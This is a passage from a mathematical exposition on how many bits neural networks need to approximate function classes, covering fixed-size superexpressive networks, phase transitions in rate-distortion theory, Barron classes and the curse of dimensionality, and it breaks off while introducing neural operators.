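*When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) describes two further results from the same year on Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Chakrabarti and colleagues found tasks for which a single bit of precision determines whether a Transformer can express the solution. Brösamle and Eckstein keep the precision low and let depth and width grow instead.

These theorems concern what networks can compute, but a counting argument still gives a minimum size. A 16-bit format has at most 65,536 numbers, so a table that lists a 16-bit output for every input takes about a million bits. A family of networks that can compute every function such a table can describe therefore needs about a million bits per network, however it divides them among the weights.

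## Where is the information in a network of fixed size that can approximate any function?

Maiorov and Pinkus proved in 1999 that, with a suitable activation function, a network of fixed size can approximate every continuous function on the d-dimensional unit cube to any accuracy. This activation function is smooth and strictly increasing, and rises from 0 to 1 like a sigmoid. Only the weights change with the function and the error. The approximation rate per edge is therefore infinite for every class, which seems to contradict the lower bound on network size.

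The network has two hidden layers. Bölcskei and colleagues give the layers' widths as 3d and 6d + 3, but Cheng and colleagues point out that in the original formula each node of the second layer has its own first layer. An ordinary network therefore needs (3d + 1)(6d + 3) neurons, or 105 instead of 21 when d = 2.

### A library inside the activation

We can list all polynomials in one variable with rational coefficients as p₁, p₂, p₃, …. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes an activation function σ whose graph on the interval [2i, 2i + 1] is a copy of p_i on [0,1], with straight lines joining the copies. These polynomials come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on [0,1], so a single neuron, σ(x + 2i), can approximate any such function to any accuracy with a suitable choice of i. A theorem of Kolmogorov builds every continuous function of d variables from sums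 and compositions of functions of one variable, and the number of these depends only on d.

The bias 2i contains all the information about f, just as the index did in the dictionary that could approximate everything with one term. At an error of 0.01, the packing argument shows that at least one of the tent functions requires a bias of at least 2⁵⁰. At 0.005 the bound is 2¹⁰⁰, so halving the error squares this lower bound. At an error of one millionth, some function requires a bias with more than 150,000 decimal digits.

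### Which assumption fails

A fixed-size network that can approximate any function must violate at least one condition of the theorem that limits the effective rate to γ\*. Its weights grow too fast, or its activation function is too irregular for the weights to be rounded safely.

Bölcskei and colleagues show that if the activation function is regular enough, the weights must grow faster than every polynomial in 1/ε as the error ε shrinks. If they did not, then for any γ we could set ε = M^(−γ) and get networks with at most M edges, weights polynomial in M and an error of M^(−γ). The effective rate would then be infinite, which the theorem rules out.

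Li and colleagues prove a much stronger statement for a fixed architecture with a Lipschitz activation function. To approximate all functions of Hölder smoothness α, with α at most 1, the largest weight T must satisfy

$$\log T\ \ge\ c\,\varepsilon^{-d/\alpha}.$$

At fixed depth, each weight can safely be rounded to on the order of log T + log(1/ε) digits. Because the number of weights is also fixed, these digits can add up to the required ε^(−d/α) bits only if log T is at least on the order of ε^(−d/α). The paper's own activation function, which combines a triangular wave and an exponential piece, attains this order with six hidden layers and at most 8d + 27 nonzero parameters (in L^p norms with finite p).

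If the activation function has jumps, the rounding argument fails and the weights need not be so large. A network could use a bias below 1 to read a table of values squeezed into the interval from 0 to 1 with ever narrower steps. The information would then be in the bias's digits after the decimal point. The limit for quantised weights still applies, because it holds for every activation function.

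### Turning at unrelated speeds

The library activation has no simple formula, but later constructions do. Mao and Xu give a very short example for functions on [0,1],

$$\theta_1\cos\big(\theta_2\cos(\lfloor\theta_3x\rfloor)\big),$$

where ⌊t⌋ is t rounded down to a whole number. With three parameters, this expression comes as close as one likes to every continuous function.

The parameter θ₃ divides the interval into cells numbered 0, 1, 2, …, and θ₁ sets the scale of the output. In cell n, the outer cosine acts on the angle θ₂ cos n. As θ₂ increases, the angles for different cells turn at different speeds, and no speed is a rational linear combination of the others. The angles therefore come arbitrarily close to every combination of positions, including one that gives the right value in every cell.

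Finding that moment can take a very long time. If each of 100 angles must be in a particular hundredth of the circle, only one in 10²⁰⁰ values of θ₂ works. Writing down a number that large takes about 200 digits, about as many as writing down the 100 positions directly, so θ₂ is in effect a table of the function's values.

Yarotsky (2021), in *Elementary superexpressive activations*, used this idea to prove that fixed-size networks with sine and arcsine activations can approximate every continuous function. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but gives no formula for them, and Yarotsky considered computing them infeasible even for small problems. Zhang, Shen and Yang, in *Deep Network Approximation* (2021), needed only one activation function, with 11 hidden layers of width at most 36d(2d + 1). For d = 2, the width is at most 360 and the network has at most 81,555 nonzero parameters.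 *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (2026) extends such results to approximating a function and its first derivatives together.

A network of fixed size cannot approximate every continuous function if it uses ReLUs, sigmoids or most other common activation functions. Yarotsky shows that the output of such a network can oscillate only a limited number of times along a line, whatever its weights, and some continuous functions oscillate more often than that.

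### Reading one stored integer

Cheng and colleagues construct networks that make the storage explicit. Their network divides the cube into small cells, finds the address of the cell that contains the input x, and reads that cell's value from one stored integer N:

$$r(x)=\sum_{j=1}^d (M+1)^{j-1}\lfloor Mx_j\rfloor,\qquad \Phi(x)=-R+\delta\,\varrho\big(N+r(x)\big).$$

Here M is the number of cells along each side, not the number of edges. R is a bound on |f|, δ is the spacing between the allowed output values, and ϱ is the activation function. It rounds negative inputs down and acts as a lookup table on nonnegative inputs.

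As an example, we divide the unit square into four quarters with the values 2, 0, 3 and 1. Read as digits in base 4, these make the integer

$$2\cdot 64+0\cdot 16+3\cdot 4+1=141.$$

Suppose the table lists the four base-4 digits of 0, then those of 1, then those of 2, and so on, giving each digit an interval of length 1. The digits of 141 then start at 4 × 141 = 564.

| Quarter | Address | Value | Place in the table |
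|---|---|---|---|
| Lower left | 0 | 2 | 564 |
| Lower right | 1 | 0 | 565 |
| Upper left | 2 | 3 | 566 |
| Upper right | 3 | 1 | 567 |

For the input (0.3, 0.8), two neurons double the coordinates and round them down to 0 and 1. Their weighted sum, 0 + 2 × 1, is the address 2. The third neuron adds the bias 564 to this address and returns the entry at 566, which is 3. If R = 1 and δ = ½, the output is −1 + 3/2 = ½.

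The actual construction uses one table for all bases and lengths, and has extra cells for points where a coordinate equals 1. For these four values it uses base 5 and stores the integer 1,276. The principle is the same, and for a given grid only the stored integer depends on f.

A ReLU network needs many layers to extract the bits of a long number, but here a single neuron is enough because its activation function extracts them.

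### The smallest possible number of neurons

The network has d neurons in its first hidden layer and one in its second. Cheng and colleagues prove that for d ≥ 2, this total of d + 1 is the minimum at any depth and for every locally integrable activation function. Local integrability is a mild condition that still allows jumps.

If the first layer has fewer than d neurons, x can move in some direction without changing the input to any of them, so the network's output is constant along that direction. The largest coordinate difference between x and the centre of the cube is a function that rises from 0 to ½ along every line from the centre to the boundary. The network is constant along at least one of these lines, so its maximum error in approximating this function is at least ¼.

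A single hidden layer of fixed width isn't enough either. Each of its neurons varies in only one direction, so its derivative at right angles to that direction is zero. Taking n such derivatives, one for each neuron, reduces a network of n neurons to zero, but never reduces the function exp(x₁² + ... + x_d²) to zero. Cheng and colleagues use this difference to derive a positive lower bound on the error. A network that can approximate any function therefore needs at least d neurons in the first layer and at least one more in a later layer.

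In one dimension a single neuron is enough, as in the library example. For d = 2, achieving the minimum of three neurons in the maximum norm requires a discontinuous activation function, but a continuous one is enough in L^p norms with finite p.

### How long is the integer?

For functions of Hölder smoothness α, the grid needs on the order of ε^(−d/α) cells. The version that stores one digit per cell uses on the order of log(1/ε) bits for each, so its total is on the order of ε^(−d/α) log(1/ε) bits, which exceeds the metric entropy by a logarithmic factor.

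Cheng and colleagues remove that factor by storing differences between neighbouring cells. The grid is fine enough that neighbouring values differ by at most two steps, so each difference is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 and fits into one base-5 digit. A fixed tree connects every cell to a starting cell, and the activation function adds up the differences along the path. In the example, the starting value is 2 and the differences are −2 to the lower right, 1 to the upper left, and −2 from the upper left to the upper right. Adding the differences along the path to the upper right gives 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, the correct value. Like the zigzag code, this takes a fixed number of bits per cell, and the total is of order ε^(−d/α), which matches the entropy.

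They also built these networks in exact arithmetic. For the function ½ sin(πx₁) cos(πx₂), the stored integers have the following lengths in bits.

| Error ε | Cells | One digit per cell | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 2,704 | 30,834 | 6,289 |
| 1/32 | 41,209 | 631,770 | 95,699 |
| 1/128 | 649,636 | 12,544,008 | 1,508,426 |

All three rows describe networks with three neurons and at most nine parameters. At an error of 1/128, the integer takes about 19 bits per cell with digits and 2.3 with differences.

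Other ways of packing the values can need far more bits. *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) assigns each cell its own divisor and stores one integer whose remainders are the cell values. The Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees that such an integer exists if no two divisors share a factor. With four cells and four possible values, the paper's formula gives the divisors 121, 241, 361 and 481, so the integer can be as large as five billion, whereas four base-4 digits never exceed 255. For Lipschitz functions, the paper's bound on the length of the largest parameter is of order ε^(−2d) log(1/ε) bits, roughly the square of the entropy.

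### Why the activation is free

None of these counts includes the infinite table in ϱ, because minimax code length covers only the bits that depend on f. The encoder and decoder can agree on the table beforehand, just as they agree on the wavelets in a sum of wavelets.

The activation function must be fixed before f is chosen. Otherwise, we could use f itself as the activation function, and one neuron would compute f exactly with almost no stored bits. Letting the activation function depend on the error ε is less of a problem, because the minimax theory allows the decoder to depend on ε, though not on f. Fan and colleagues describe a 2022 construction by Beknazaryan in which the activation function changes with ε.

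The information is in the integer that encodes the function's values, not in the infinite table. Cheng and colleagues show this with a second construction, which replaces the table with a simple activation function, 2^t − 1 for negative t and ⌊t⌋ otherwise. The network needs d + 3 neurons and reads the integer's digits by division. In the example, the four values, written as base-4 digits with the first cell's value last, make the integer 114. For address 2, the network computes ⌊114/16⌋ = 7 and ⌊114/64⌋ = 1, and then 7 − 4 × 1 = 3. The integer still needs on the order of ε^(−d/α) log(1/ε) bits.

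### What three neurons cost in practice

A decoder that the theory does not count can still take a long time to run. Using the digit table requires knowing where the block for the right base begins. The theory does not count this position because it does not depend on f, but computing it took more than 88% of the construction time in all 28 of Cheng and colleagues' test cases. In the largest case, a function of three variables with an error of 1/16, it took 55 hours. One could compute the position once and reuse it for other functions. The other two constructions avoid most of this computation and took less than a fifth of a second for the same function.

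Every evaluation also has to work with an integer millions of bits long. In that largest case, one evaluation took 242 milliseconds with the digit table and 98 milliseconds with differences. It took 0.19 milliseconds with the short formula, because dividing by a power of two just shifts the binary digits.

Ordinary hardware can't store such weights, since a standard 64-bit floating-point number has only 53 significant binary digits. Small errors in the weights can also make the output wrong. If the bias in the four-cell example is 565 instead of 564, the values become 0, 3, 1 and 2, so an error of 0.2% in one weight changes the output in every quarter of the square.

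Cheng and colleagues say that their results concern what networks can represent, not how to train them, and that a network with the fewest possible neurons may still need a lot of memory and computation. They describe their table-based activation functions as lookup functions, not practical nonlinearities. Some related activation functions are trainable. Li and colleagues report that networks with an adjustable triangular wave performed competitively on industrial fault-diagnosis benchmarks. But a parameter of ordinary precision can't store millions of bits, so these experiments don't test the mechanism that gives arbitrary accuracy at fixed size.

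The match with the entropy also holds only for α ≤ 1. For functions with smoothness s > 1, the entropy is only of order ε^(−d/s), but Cheng and colleagues' networks still need at least order ε^(−d) bits because their output is constant on each cell. Fan and colleagues store Taylor polynomials instead, which reduces the length of the network's largest parameter to order ε^(−2d/s) log(1/ε). For s > 2 this length grows more slowly than ε^(−d) but is still roughly the square of the entropy. Whether a network of fixed size can reach ε^(−d/s) bits for smoother functions is an open problem.

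## Does the limit apply to typical functions or only to the worst ones?

The code length of a class depends on its hardest members. In principle, a few very hard functions could determine the optimal exponent while nearly all the others are much easier to encode. The theorem of Bölcskei and colleagues doesn't exclude this, because it only guarantees that some function in the class has a large error at infinitely many network sizes.

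To say that most functions are hard, we need a probability distribution on the class. For a single error, we can make the 2⁴⁹ tent functions from the packing argument equally likely. A 39-bit code has at most 2³⁹ outputs, and each output is within 0.01 of at most one tent function, so the code achieves that error for at most one function in 1,024. At an error of one millionth, there are 2^499,999 such functions. Networks with fewer than 4,096 edges and 16 bits per weight can be encoded in 413,721 bits, so they can approximate at most a fraction 2^(−86,278) of these functions to within that error.

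But each of the 2⁴⁹ functions takes only 49 bits to describe exactly, so this distribution stops being hard as the error shrinks. Fully answering the objection requires one distribution that is hard at every small error and for every code.

### Coin flips at every scale

We can get such a distribution for the slope class by adding up tents of all sizes. At each level m = 0, 1, 2, ..., we divide [0,1] into 2^m equal intervals and put a tent on each, pointing up or down according to a coin flip. The tents at level m have slope 1/((m+1)(m+2)). These slopes add up to 1 over all levels, so the sum f is always in the class.

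For any fixed function g, we can bound the probability that f is within 0.01 of g. At x = ½ only the largest tent is nonzero, so f(½) is either ¼ or −¼. At most one of these values is within 0.01 of g(½), so f can be that close to g only if the first coin flip comes out one particular way. At ¼ and ¾ only the first two levels matter, and the tents at level 1 have height 1/24, so their two flips are constrained in the same way. So are the four flips at level 2, where the tents have height 1/96, still slightly more than 0.01. All seven flips must therefore come out one particular way, so the probability is at most 2⁻⁷. For an error of one millionth, the same argument uses 12 levels and 4,095 flips.

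Every function that an ℓ-bit code describes to within ε lies in one of 2^ℓ balls of radius ε. If a random function falls in any given ball of that radius with probability at most 2^(−4,095), a 4,000-bit code describes it to within ε with probability at most 2^4,000 × 2^(−4,095) = 2^(−95). This holds for every 4,000-bit code, because the bound doesn't depend on where the balls are centred.

The number of flips that matter is of order 1/(ε log²(1/ε)). For small ε, this exceeds ε^(−1/γ) for every γ above 1. The optimal exponent of the class is 1, so random functions of this kind have the same exponent as the worst ones. They may still be easier by a large factor, since 4,095 flips is less than a hundredth of the worst-case bound of 499,999 bits.

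### The phase transition

Grohs, Klotz and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Phase Transitions in Rate Distortion Theory and Deep Learning*, prove a general theorem of this kind for error in the L² norm. It covers two types of class on a bounded domain in d dimensions whose boundary is not too irregular (a Lipschitz domain):

| Class | Condition | Optimal exponent γ\* |
|---|---|---|
| Besov ball, smoothness s, 0 < p, q ≤ ∞ | s > d·max(1/p − 1/2, 0) | s/d |
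| Sobolev ball, k derivatives in L^p, 1 ≤ p ≤ ∞ | k > d·max(1/p − 1/2, 0) | k/d |

The conditions make the classes compact or nearly compact in L². The slope class is the Sobolev ball with k = 1, d = 1 and p = ∞.

For each of these classes, Grohs and colleagues construct a probability distribution with the following property. Consider any family of codes, one for each length ℓ. If γ is below γ\*, some family achieves an error of order ℓ^(−γ) for every function in the class. If γ is above γ\*, every family achieves it only on a set of probability zero. They call this jump from everything to almost nothing a phase transition. (At γ\* itself, some family still works for every function.)

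This holds only if we choose the codes before drawing the function, since any single function on its own takes no bits.

As in the tent example, the proof depends on small balls having small probability. For every γ above γ\*, there are positive constants c and ε₀ such that

$$P\big(\text{ball of radius }\varepsilon\big)\le 2^{-c\,\varepsilon^{-1/\gamma}}\qquad\text{for every centre and every }\varepsilon<\varepsilon_0 .$$

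Adding up 2^ℓ balls gives a bound for every code of length ℓ:

$$\Pr\big(\|f-D(E(f))\|\le\varepsilon\big)\le 2^{\,\ell-c\,\varepsilon^{-1/\gamma}} .$$

If we set ε to a constant times ℓ^(−γ), this probability falls below 2^(−ℓ) once ℓ is large enough. These probabilities have a finite sum, so a random function almost surely meets the target at only finitely many lengths. The same function is therefore hard at all small errors, whereas the minimax theorem allows a different hard function at each error.

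### Building the distribution

In infinitely many dimensions, no useful notion of volume gives all balls of the same radius the same volume, so a uniform distribution is not available. Grohs and colleagues therefore work with one wavelet level at a time. They take this technique from Maiorov, Meir and Ratsaby, who had earlier proved a similar result for sums of ridge functions (functions that vary in only one direction).

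Level m has about 2^(dm) wavelet coefficients. In a Besov ball with q = ∞, the coefficients at each level can be any point in a finite-dimensional ball, regardless of the other levels. That ball has radius 2^(−αm), where α = s + d(1/2 − 1/p), and its shape depends on p. For p = ∞ it is a cube. Grohs and colleagues draw a point uniformly and independently from each level's ball. For finite q they first shrink the ball at level m by a factor of m^(2/q) so that all the levels together stay within the class, which is also the purpose of the tents' decreasing slopes.

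To bound the probability of a small ball, they look at just one level. Suppose it has n coefficients. The chance that they all land within ε of a given point is at most the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius ε divided by the volume of the region from which they are drawn. For q = ∞ this ratio is at most

$$\big(K\,\varepsilon\,n^{s/d}\big)^n$$

for some constant K. If n is a small enough multiple of ε^(−d/s), the expression in brackets is below ½. The probability is then below 2^(−n), and n is of the order that the optimal exponent s/d predicts.

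The wavelets turn the random coefficients into a random function and preserve distances up to a constant factor. The result extends to Sobolev balls because, for 1 < p < ∞, they lie between two Besov balls with the same exponent. The cases p = 1 and p = ∞ need a longer argument.

### Random targets for networks

The string encoding of networks carries the result over to approximation. Let M be the number of nonzero weights and biases. Grohs and colleagues allow each weight about σ(log₂ M)² binary digits after the point, for some fixed whole number σ, and a size of up to about M^(σ log₂ M). The activation function can be any fixed measurable function, and the depth is unrestricted. For a random f and every γ above γ\*, the probability that any such network is within ε of f is at most

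$$\min\Big\{1,\ 2^{\,C M\lceil\log_2(1+M)\rceil^2-c\,\varepsilon^{-1/\gamma}}\Big\},\qquad C=4+4\lceil\log_2(4ed)\rceil+8\sigma,$$

provided that ε is below ε₀. Here e is Euler's number. Since the bound covers the best network for each f, it also covers whatever network a learning procedure finds, including one that learns from samples.

For example, the slope class with σ = 1 has C = 28. We set the error ε to one millionth, γ to 1.01 and, purely for illustration, c to 1, and we assume that ε is below ε₀. Then ε^(−1/γ) is about 872,156.

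| M | First term of the exponent | Bound on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 137,200 | 2^(−734,956) |
| 300 | 680,400 | 2^(−191,756) |
| 384 | 870,912 | 2^(−1,244) |
| 385 | 873,180 | 1 |

One more weight raises the bound from practically zero to 1, where it excludes nothing. The real threshold could be far lower, because the proof's constants get worse as γ approaches γ\*. For Besov balls with q = 1 and γ\* = 1, the formula for c contains the factor (γ − 1)^(2/γ), which is about 1/9,000 at γ = 1.01. With that factor included and the other constants still equal to 1, the bound in this example would exclude at most 15 weights for any γ. The theorem is therefore useful for growth rates, but the tent count gives much better numbers at a particular error.

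In the theorem's version for single functions, the number of weights needed for almost every f is not bounded by any constant times ε^(−τ) when τ < 1/γ\*. The function x²/2, which ReLU networks approximate with very few edges, is therefore an exception. On the unit cube, ReLU networks can approximate every function in the class with at most order ε^(−1/γ\*) log(1/ε) weights, so typical functions are about as hard as the worst ones. The doubled rates of very deep networks don't contradict this, because those networks need far more digits per weight than the theorem allows.

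### Kolmogorov's count and Shannon's

Kolmogorov's entropy is a worst-case count, while Shannon's theory limits only the average error. For a random function X, Shannon's rate R(ε) is the smallest amount of information, in bits, that an approximation must carry about X if its root-mean-square error is to be at most ε. Any code that keeps the error below ε for every function also keeps the average below ε, so if X always lies in the class C,

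$$R(\varepsilon)\le L(\varepsilon,C).$$

Donoho compared the two counts in *Counting Bits with Kolmogorov and Shannon*, one of the 1997 Wald Lectures. For Sobolev classes with error in L², the Kolmogorov entropy is asymptotically equal to the largest Shannon rate of any random function in the class, as *Quantized Estimation of Gaussian Sequence Models in Euclidean Balls* (2014) reports. The worst case therefore needs asymptotically no more bits than the average case under the least favourable distribution. That distribution may change with the error ε. Grohs and colleagues need a single distribution that works for every ε, but they match only the exponent.

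Gaussian processes show what happens with other distributions. We can write such a process as a sum of orthogonal functions with independent random coefficients whose variances are λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …. In Kolmogorov's formula for Shannon's rate, coefficients with variance below a threshold θ get no bits, and each of the others gets ½ log₂(λ_j/θ) bits. By this formula, Brownian motion on [0,1], a continuous random path with independent increments, needs about 29 bits spread over 20 coefficients when ε = 0.1.

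Luschgy and Pagès (2004), in *Sharp Asymptotics of the Functional Quantization Problem for Gaussian Processes*, prove that when the variances fall like j^(−b) with b > 1, the logarithm of the number of code words actually needed is asymptotically equal to this rate. Donoho had also stated this result, presenting it as a consequence of Shannon's theory. Luschgy and Pagès needed tools from outside that theory and say that their proof does not support Donoho's view.

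For Brownian motion, the number of bits is about 0.29/ε², so the exponent is ½. But Kolmogorov's count for the set of all possible paths is infinite, because a path can come close to any continuous function that starts at 0.

The average and worst-case bit counts can also differ within a compact class. Integrating Brownian motion and dividing the result by 3 gives a random function that belongs to the slope class more than 99% of the time. About 3,300 bits are enough to encode this random function with a root-mean-square error of one millionth, by the formula of Luschgy and Pagès. The worst function in the slope class needs at least 26,000 bits at the same L² error, by the hypercube argument with tents. Halving the error multiplies the average count by about 1.6 and the worst-case count by 2.

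The exponents agree under the small-ball condition. If every ball of radius ε has a probability of at most 2^(−cε^(−1/γ)), a code with cε^(−1/γ)/2 bits almost always has an error above ε, so its average error is about ε or more. The average count then grows at least as fast as ε^(−1/γ). If this holds for every γ above γ\*, the average count has the same exponent as the worst-case count. For the Gaussian processes above, Shannon's rate and the negative logarithm of the probability of a small ball around zero are always of the same order. *On mm-entropy of a Banach space with a Gaussian measure* (2023) finds a similar relation in a broad class of spaces, over a certain range of errors.

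### Are real targets drawn from such a distribution?

Grohs and colleagues built their distribution to be hard, and their proof gives no reason to think that the functions people want to approximate follow it. The distribution isn't very unusual, since they say that a modified proof gives a Gaussian distribution restricted to the class. But integrated Brownian motion is also Gaussian, and its typical functions are much easier to approximate than the worst ones in the slope class.

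A small change to a hard distribution can also remove its phase transition. Suppose we draw from an easier family of functions 1% of the time and from the hard distribution otherwise. The new distribution is close to the old one, but a code designed for the easier family now works with probability at least 1%, so the phase transition is gone. Grohs and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions on the class, distributions with a phase transition are exceptional among those that give every individual function probability zero.

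What counts as typical therefore depends on the distribution. Suppose a class C contains a smaller class with a larger optimal exponent. Some family of codes then encodes the whole smaller class at a rate above γ\*(C), so by the theorem the smaller class has probability zero under the hard distribution. For example, the functions in a Sobolev ball that are even slightly smoother than the ball requires have probability zero. Integrated Brownian motion has this extra smoothness because its slope is continuous and has almost half a derivative of its own, which raises the exponent from 1 to 3/2.

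The theorem resolves the objection when we know only that the target is in a given Sobolev or Besov ball and have no reason to expect further structure. If the target does have further structure, such as depending on only a few of its many variables, the relevant limit is the exponent of the smaller class of functions with that structure.

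## Do neural networks avoid the curse of dimensionality when bits are counted?

The *curse of dimensionality* is the rapid growth in the resources needed to approximate a function as the number of variables increases. For functions of d variables with smoothness s, the optimal exponent is s/d, so halving the error multiplies the number of bits by 2^(d/s). For functions of 100 variables with slope at most 1, s = 1 and the factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

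The total is already hopeless at an error of 0.01 in the maximum norm. If we split each side of the 100-dimensional cube into 49 intervals, as in the packing argument for one variable, we get 49¹⁰⁰ small cubes. A pyramid on each can point up or down independently, so every code needs at least 10¹⁶⁹ bits. (Here "slope at most 1" means that f changes by no more than the largest change in any coordinate.)

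Neural networks can't avoid the curse of dimensionality when bits are counted, because a family of networks is a code for the functions it approximates. A well-known line of results shows that networks with one hidden layer of n neurons achieve an error of order n^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions, but for a different class of functions.

### Averages of neurons

A *Barron class*, named after Andrew Barron, is built from neurons of the form max(0, w·x + b)^k, where w has length 1 and b stays in a bounded interval. For k = 1 these are ReLU neurons. The class consists of all weighted sums of any number of these neurons in which the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, together with all limits of such sums.

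For example, the wave cos(2πξ·x) belongs to the class once we divide it by a constant times (1 + |ξ|)^(k+1). This factor depends on the dimension only through the length of ξ.

The rate n^(−1/2) comes from a sampling argument by Bernard Maurey, which *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-Widths* (Siegel and Xu, 2022) presents in full. Suppose the absolute values of f's weights add up to 1. If we draw n neurons at random with these values as probabilities, give each neuron the sign of its weight, and average them, the expected result is f. If no neuron has an L² norm above 1, the mean squared error is at most 1/n. At least one such draw of n neurons must do as well as the mean, so its average is within 1/√n of f.

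In any dimension, 10,000 neurons are enough to reach an error of 0.01. With 100 input variables, each neuron has 100 incoming weights and a bias. At 16 bits per number, the network takes about 16 million bits, or two megabytes.

Siegel and Xu improve the rate by sampling less. The pairs (w, b) form a d-dimensional set, which they divide into about n small patches. Within a patch, every neuron is nearly a combination of a few reference neurons, and only the small remainders have to be sampled. The k-th derivative of a neuron with respect to its parameters is a step function, and shifting a step by δ changes it by about √δ in L². The remainders on patches of width n^(−1/d) therefore have size n^(−(k+1/2)/d), and the error is of order

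$$n^{-\frac12}\cdot n^{-\frac{2k+1}{2d}} .$$

### A small class

Siegel and Xu also prove matching upper and lower bounds on the metric entropy of the Barron class in L². They give the optimal exponent

$$\gamma^*=\frac12+\frac{2k+1}{2d}.$$

The error is roughly proportional to 1/(number of bits)^s, where the exponent s is never below ½, so halving the error never requires much more than four times as many bits. For ReLU neurons and 100 variables, s is 0.515, and halving the error requires about 3.8 times as many bits.

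In their 2026 paper, Mao and Xu argue that this explains the dimension-independent rates. A Sobolev class with r derivatives in L² has exponent r/d, so for d = 100 and r = 51.5 the exponent is 0.515. In bits, the Barron class is about as small as this Sobolev class, so a fast rate on it is not evidence that networks are a better method. Networks with a hidden layer fixed in advance reach the same rate on the Sobolev class as shallow networks do on the Barron class. Mao and Xu conclude that the obstacle is a "curse of bit complexity", which depends on the class and not directly on the dimension.

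(The figure of 51.5 is less extreme than it sounds. In 100 dimensions, a function with that many derivatives in L² is only guaranteed to have about 1.5 derivatives in the ordinary pointwise sense.)

Classical methods can have dimension-independent exponents too. Mao and Xu give the example of *sparse grids*, which combine coarse grids in some variables with fine grids in others. They suit functions whose mixed derivatives, up to second order in every variable at once, are in L². The exponent of this class is 2 in every dimension. But the error bound for N grid terms is

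$$N^{-2}(\log N)^{3(d-1)},$$

and for d = 100 the logarithm has the power 297. With all constants set to 1 and natural logarithms, the bound stays above 1 from N = 3 until N reaches about 10⁴⁴⁷. An exponent that doesn't depend on dimension can still come with a cost that does. Siegel and Xu likewise warn that the constants in their improved rate may be quite large, although the constant in Maurey's simpler argument is harmless.

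Networks also don't automatically reach the rate that entropy allows for a small class. For a class of very smooth functions defined through their Fourier transforms, with ReLU neurons and 100 variables, the best network rate Mao and Xu know of has exponent 2, while entropy allows about 2.52. They don't know whether better networks would close the gap.

### Fixed neurons and chosen neurons

Mao and Xu compare each method on a class that suits it. They don't examine how well a classical method does on the Barron class, and two classes with equal exponents can still contain different functions. For example, a single ReLU neuron has a kink, so it has fewer than 1.5 derivatives in L², far fewer than 51.5.

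Siegel and Xu do answer this question for linear methods, which approximate every f from the same n-dimensional space. Polynomials of a fixed degree are one example, and networks in which only the output weights depend on f are another. On the Barron class, the best such space has a worst-case error of order

$$n^{-\frac{2k+1}{2d}},$$

without the factor n^(−1/2). The table shows what halving the L² error costs for ReLU neurons.

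| Variables | Slope at most 1: bits multiply by | Barron class, chosen neurons: number multiplies by | Barron class, fixed terms: number multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.9 | about 100 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 3.8 | about 10²⁰ |

Linear methods suffer from the curse of dimensionality on this class because it contains many simple but unrelated functions. Siegel and Xu find these among the ridge functions, each of which varies in only one direction. They choose about N^(d−1) directions and, for each direction, about N parallel strips of width 1/N. Placing a small wave on a strip gives one function, so there are about N^d functions in total. With a suitable wave, they are all nearly orthogonal.

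Suppose 2n functions are orthogonal and each has norm 1. The squared lengths of their projections onto any n-dimensional space add up to at most n, so at least one function keeps no more than half of its squared length and is approximated with an error of at least 0.7. A network can instead adapt to the function being approximated. If the functions were tents instead of waves, three ReLU neurons would reproduce any one of them exactly.

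No method can beat the limit set by the entropy of the Barron class, and the exponent is good because the class is small. But a method that works well on one small class may not work well on another, and on the Barron class a method with few terms has to choose its neurons to suit the target function f. Siegel and Xu also show that no method whose parameters depend continuously on f can improve on the rate of shallow networks.

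The second claim, though, is about the number of terms, not bits. Projecting the Barron class onto a fixed space never moves two functions further apart, so the projected functions are no harder to encode than the originals. An encoder could therefore compress the enormous list of coefficients to a reasonable length, but the decoder would still have to add up all the terms.

### Surfaces and compositions

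Another assumption that reduces the effect of dimension is that the inputs lie on a surface of low dimension m in a space of much higher dimension d. If we measure the error only on the surface, the exponent is s/m instead of s/d. For a function with slope at most 1 on a two-dimensional surface in 100-dimensional space, halving the error then takes four times as many bits instead of 2¹⁰⁰ times as many.

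Bölcskei and colleagues construct networks for such functions by covering the surface with small, nearly flat pieces and splitting f into a sum of functions, each zero outside one piece. On each piece, projecting x onto m suitable directions gives local coordinates. This projection is linear, so the first layer of a subnetwork can compute it. The rest of the subnetwork approximates a function of these m coordinates, and the output layer adds up the subnetworks' outputs.

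The projection can map distant points of the surface to the same point. On a sphere, for example, a point in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern can have the same projection onto the equatorial plane. Each subnetwork therefore also has to output zero away from its own piece. The number of pieces and the number of coordinates affect the network's size but not the exponent.

If the surface isn't fixed in advance, the code must also include bits to describe it. A surface is given by functions of m variables, one for each coordinate of the space. If these functions are at least as smooth as f, describing them takes the same order of bits as describing f.

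Compositions are another case. Suppose we can compute a function f of 128 variables with a binary tree. The first level combines the variables in pairs, the next level combines the results in pairs, and so on for seven levels, using 127 functions of two variables in total. We assume that each of these functions has slope at most 1, meaning that its output changes by no more than the larger change in its two inputs.

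Errors then simply add up from level to level, so it is enough to encode each function to within ε/7. A function of two variables takes on the order of (7/ε)² bits, and the total is of order

$$127\cdot 49\cdot\varepsilon^{-2}\approx 6{,}200\,\varepsilon^{-2}.$$

Halving the error again takes four times as many bits, whereas the slope class in 128 variables would need 2¹²⁸ times as many. The exponent is exactly ½ because the class includes functions of only two of the variables. Even if the decoder isn't told which variables belong together, 832 bits are enough to identify the tree, whatever the error.

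A deep network can copy the tree by using a small subnetwork for each function in it. Tomaso Poggio and colleagues used such trees in a 2017 review to explain when deep networks avoid the curse of dimensionality and shallow ones do not. The deep network has the advantage of matching the target's structure, but the low bit count is again a property of the function class.

### When the input is itself a function

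An *operator* takes a whole function as its input. For example, one operator maps the current temperature along a metal rod to the temperature along it an hour later. *Neural operators* are networks that approximate such maps, and people use them as fast substitutes for solving differential equations.

Lanthaler works out the metric entropy of operators with slope at most 1. These change by no more than the distance between two inputs, and for simplicity the output is a single number between −1 and 1. The lower bounds also hold when the output is a function. If K is the set of possible inputs, and H stands for metric entropy, then

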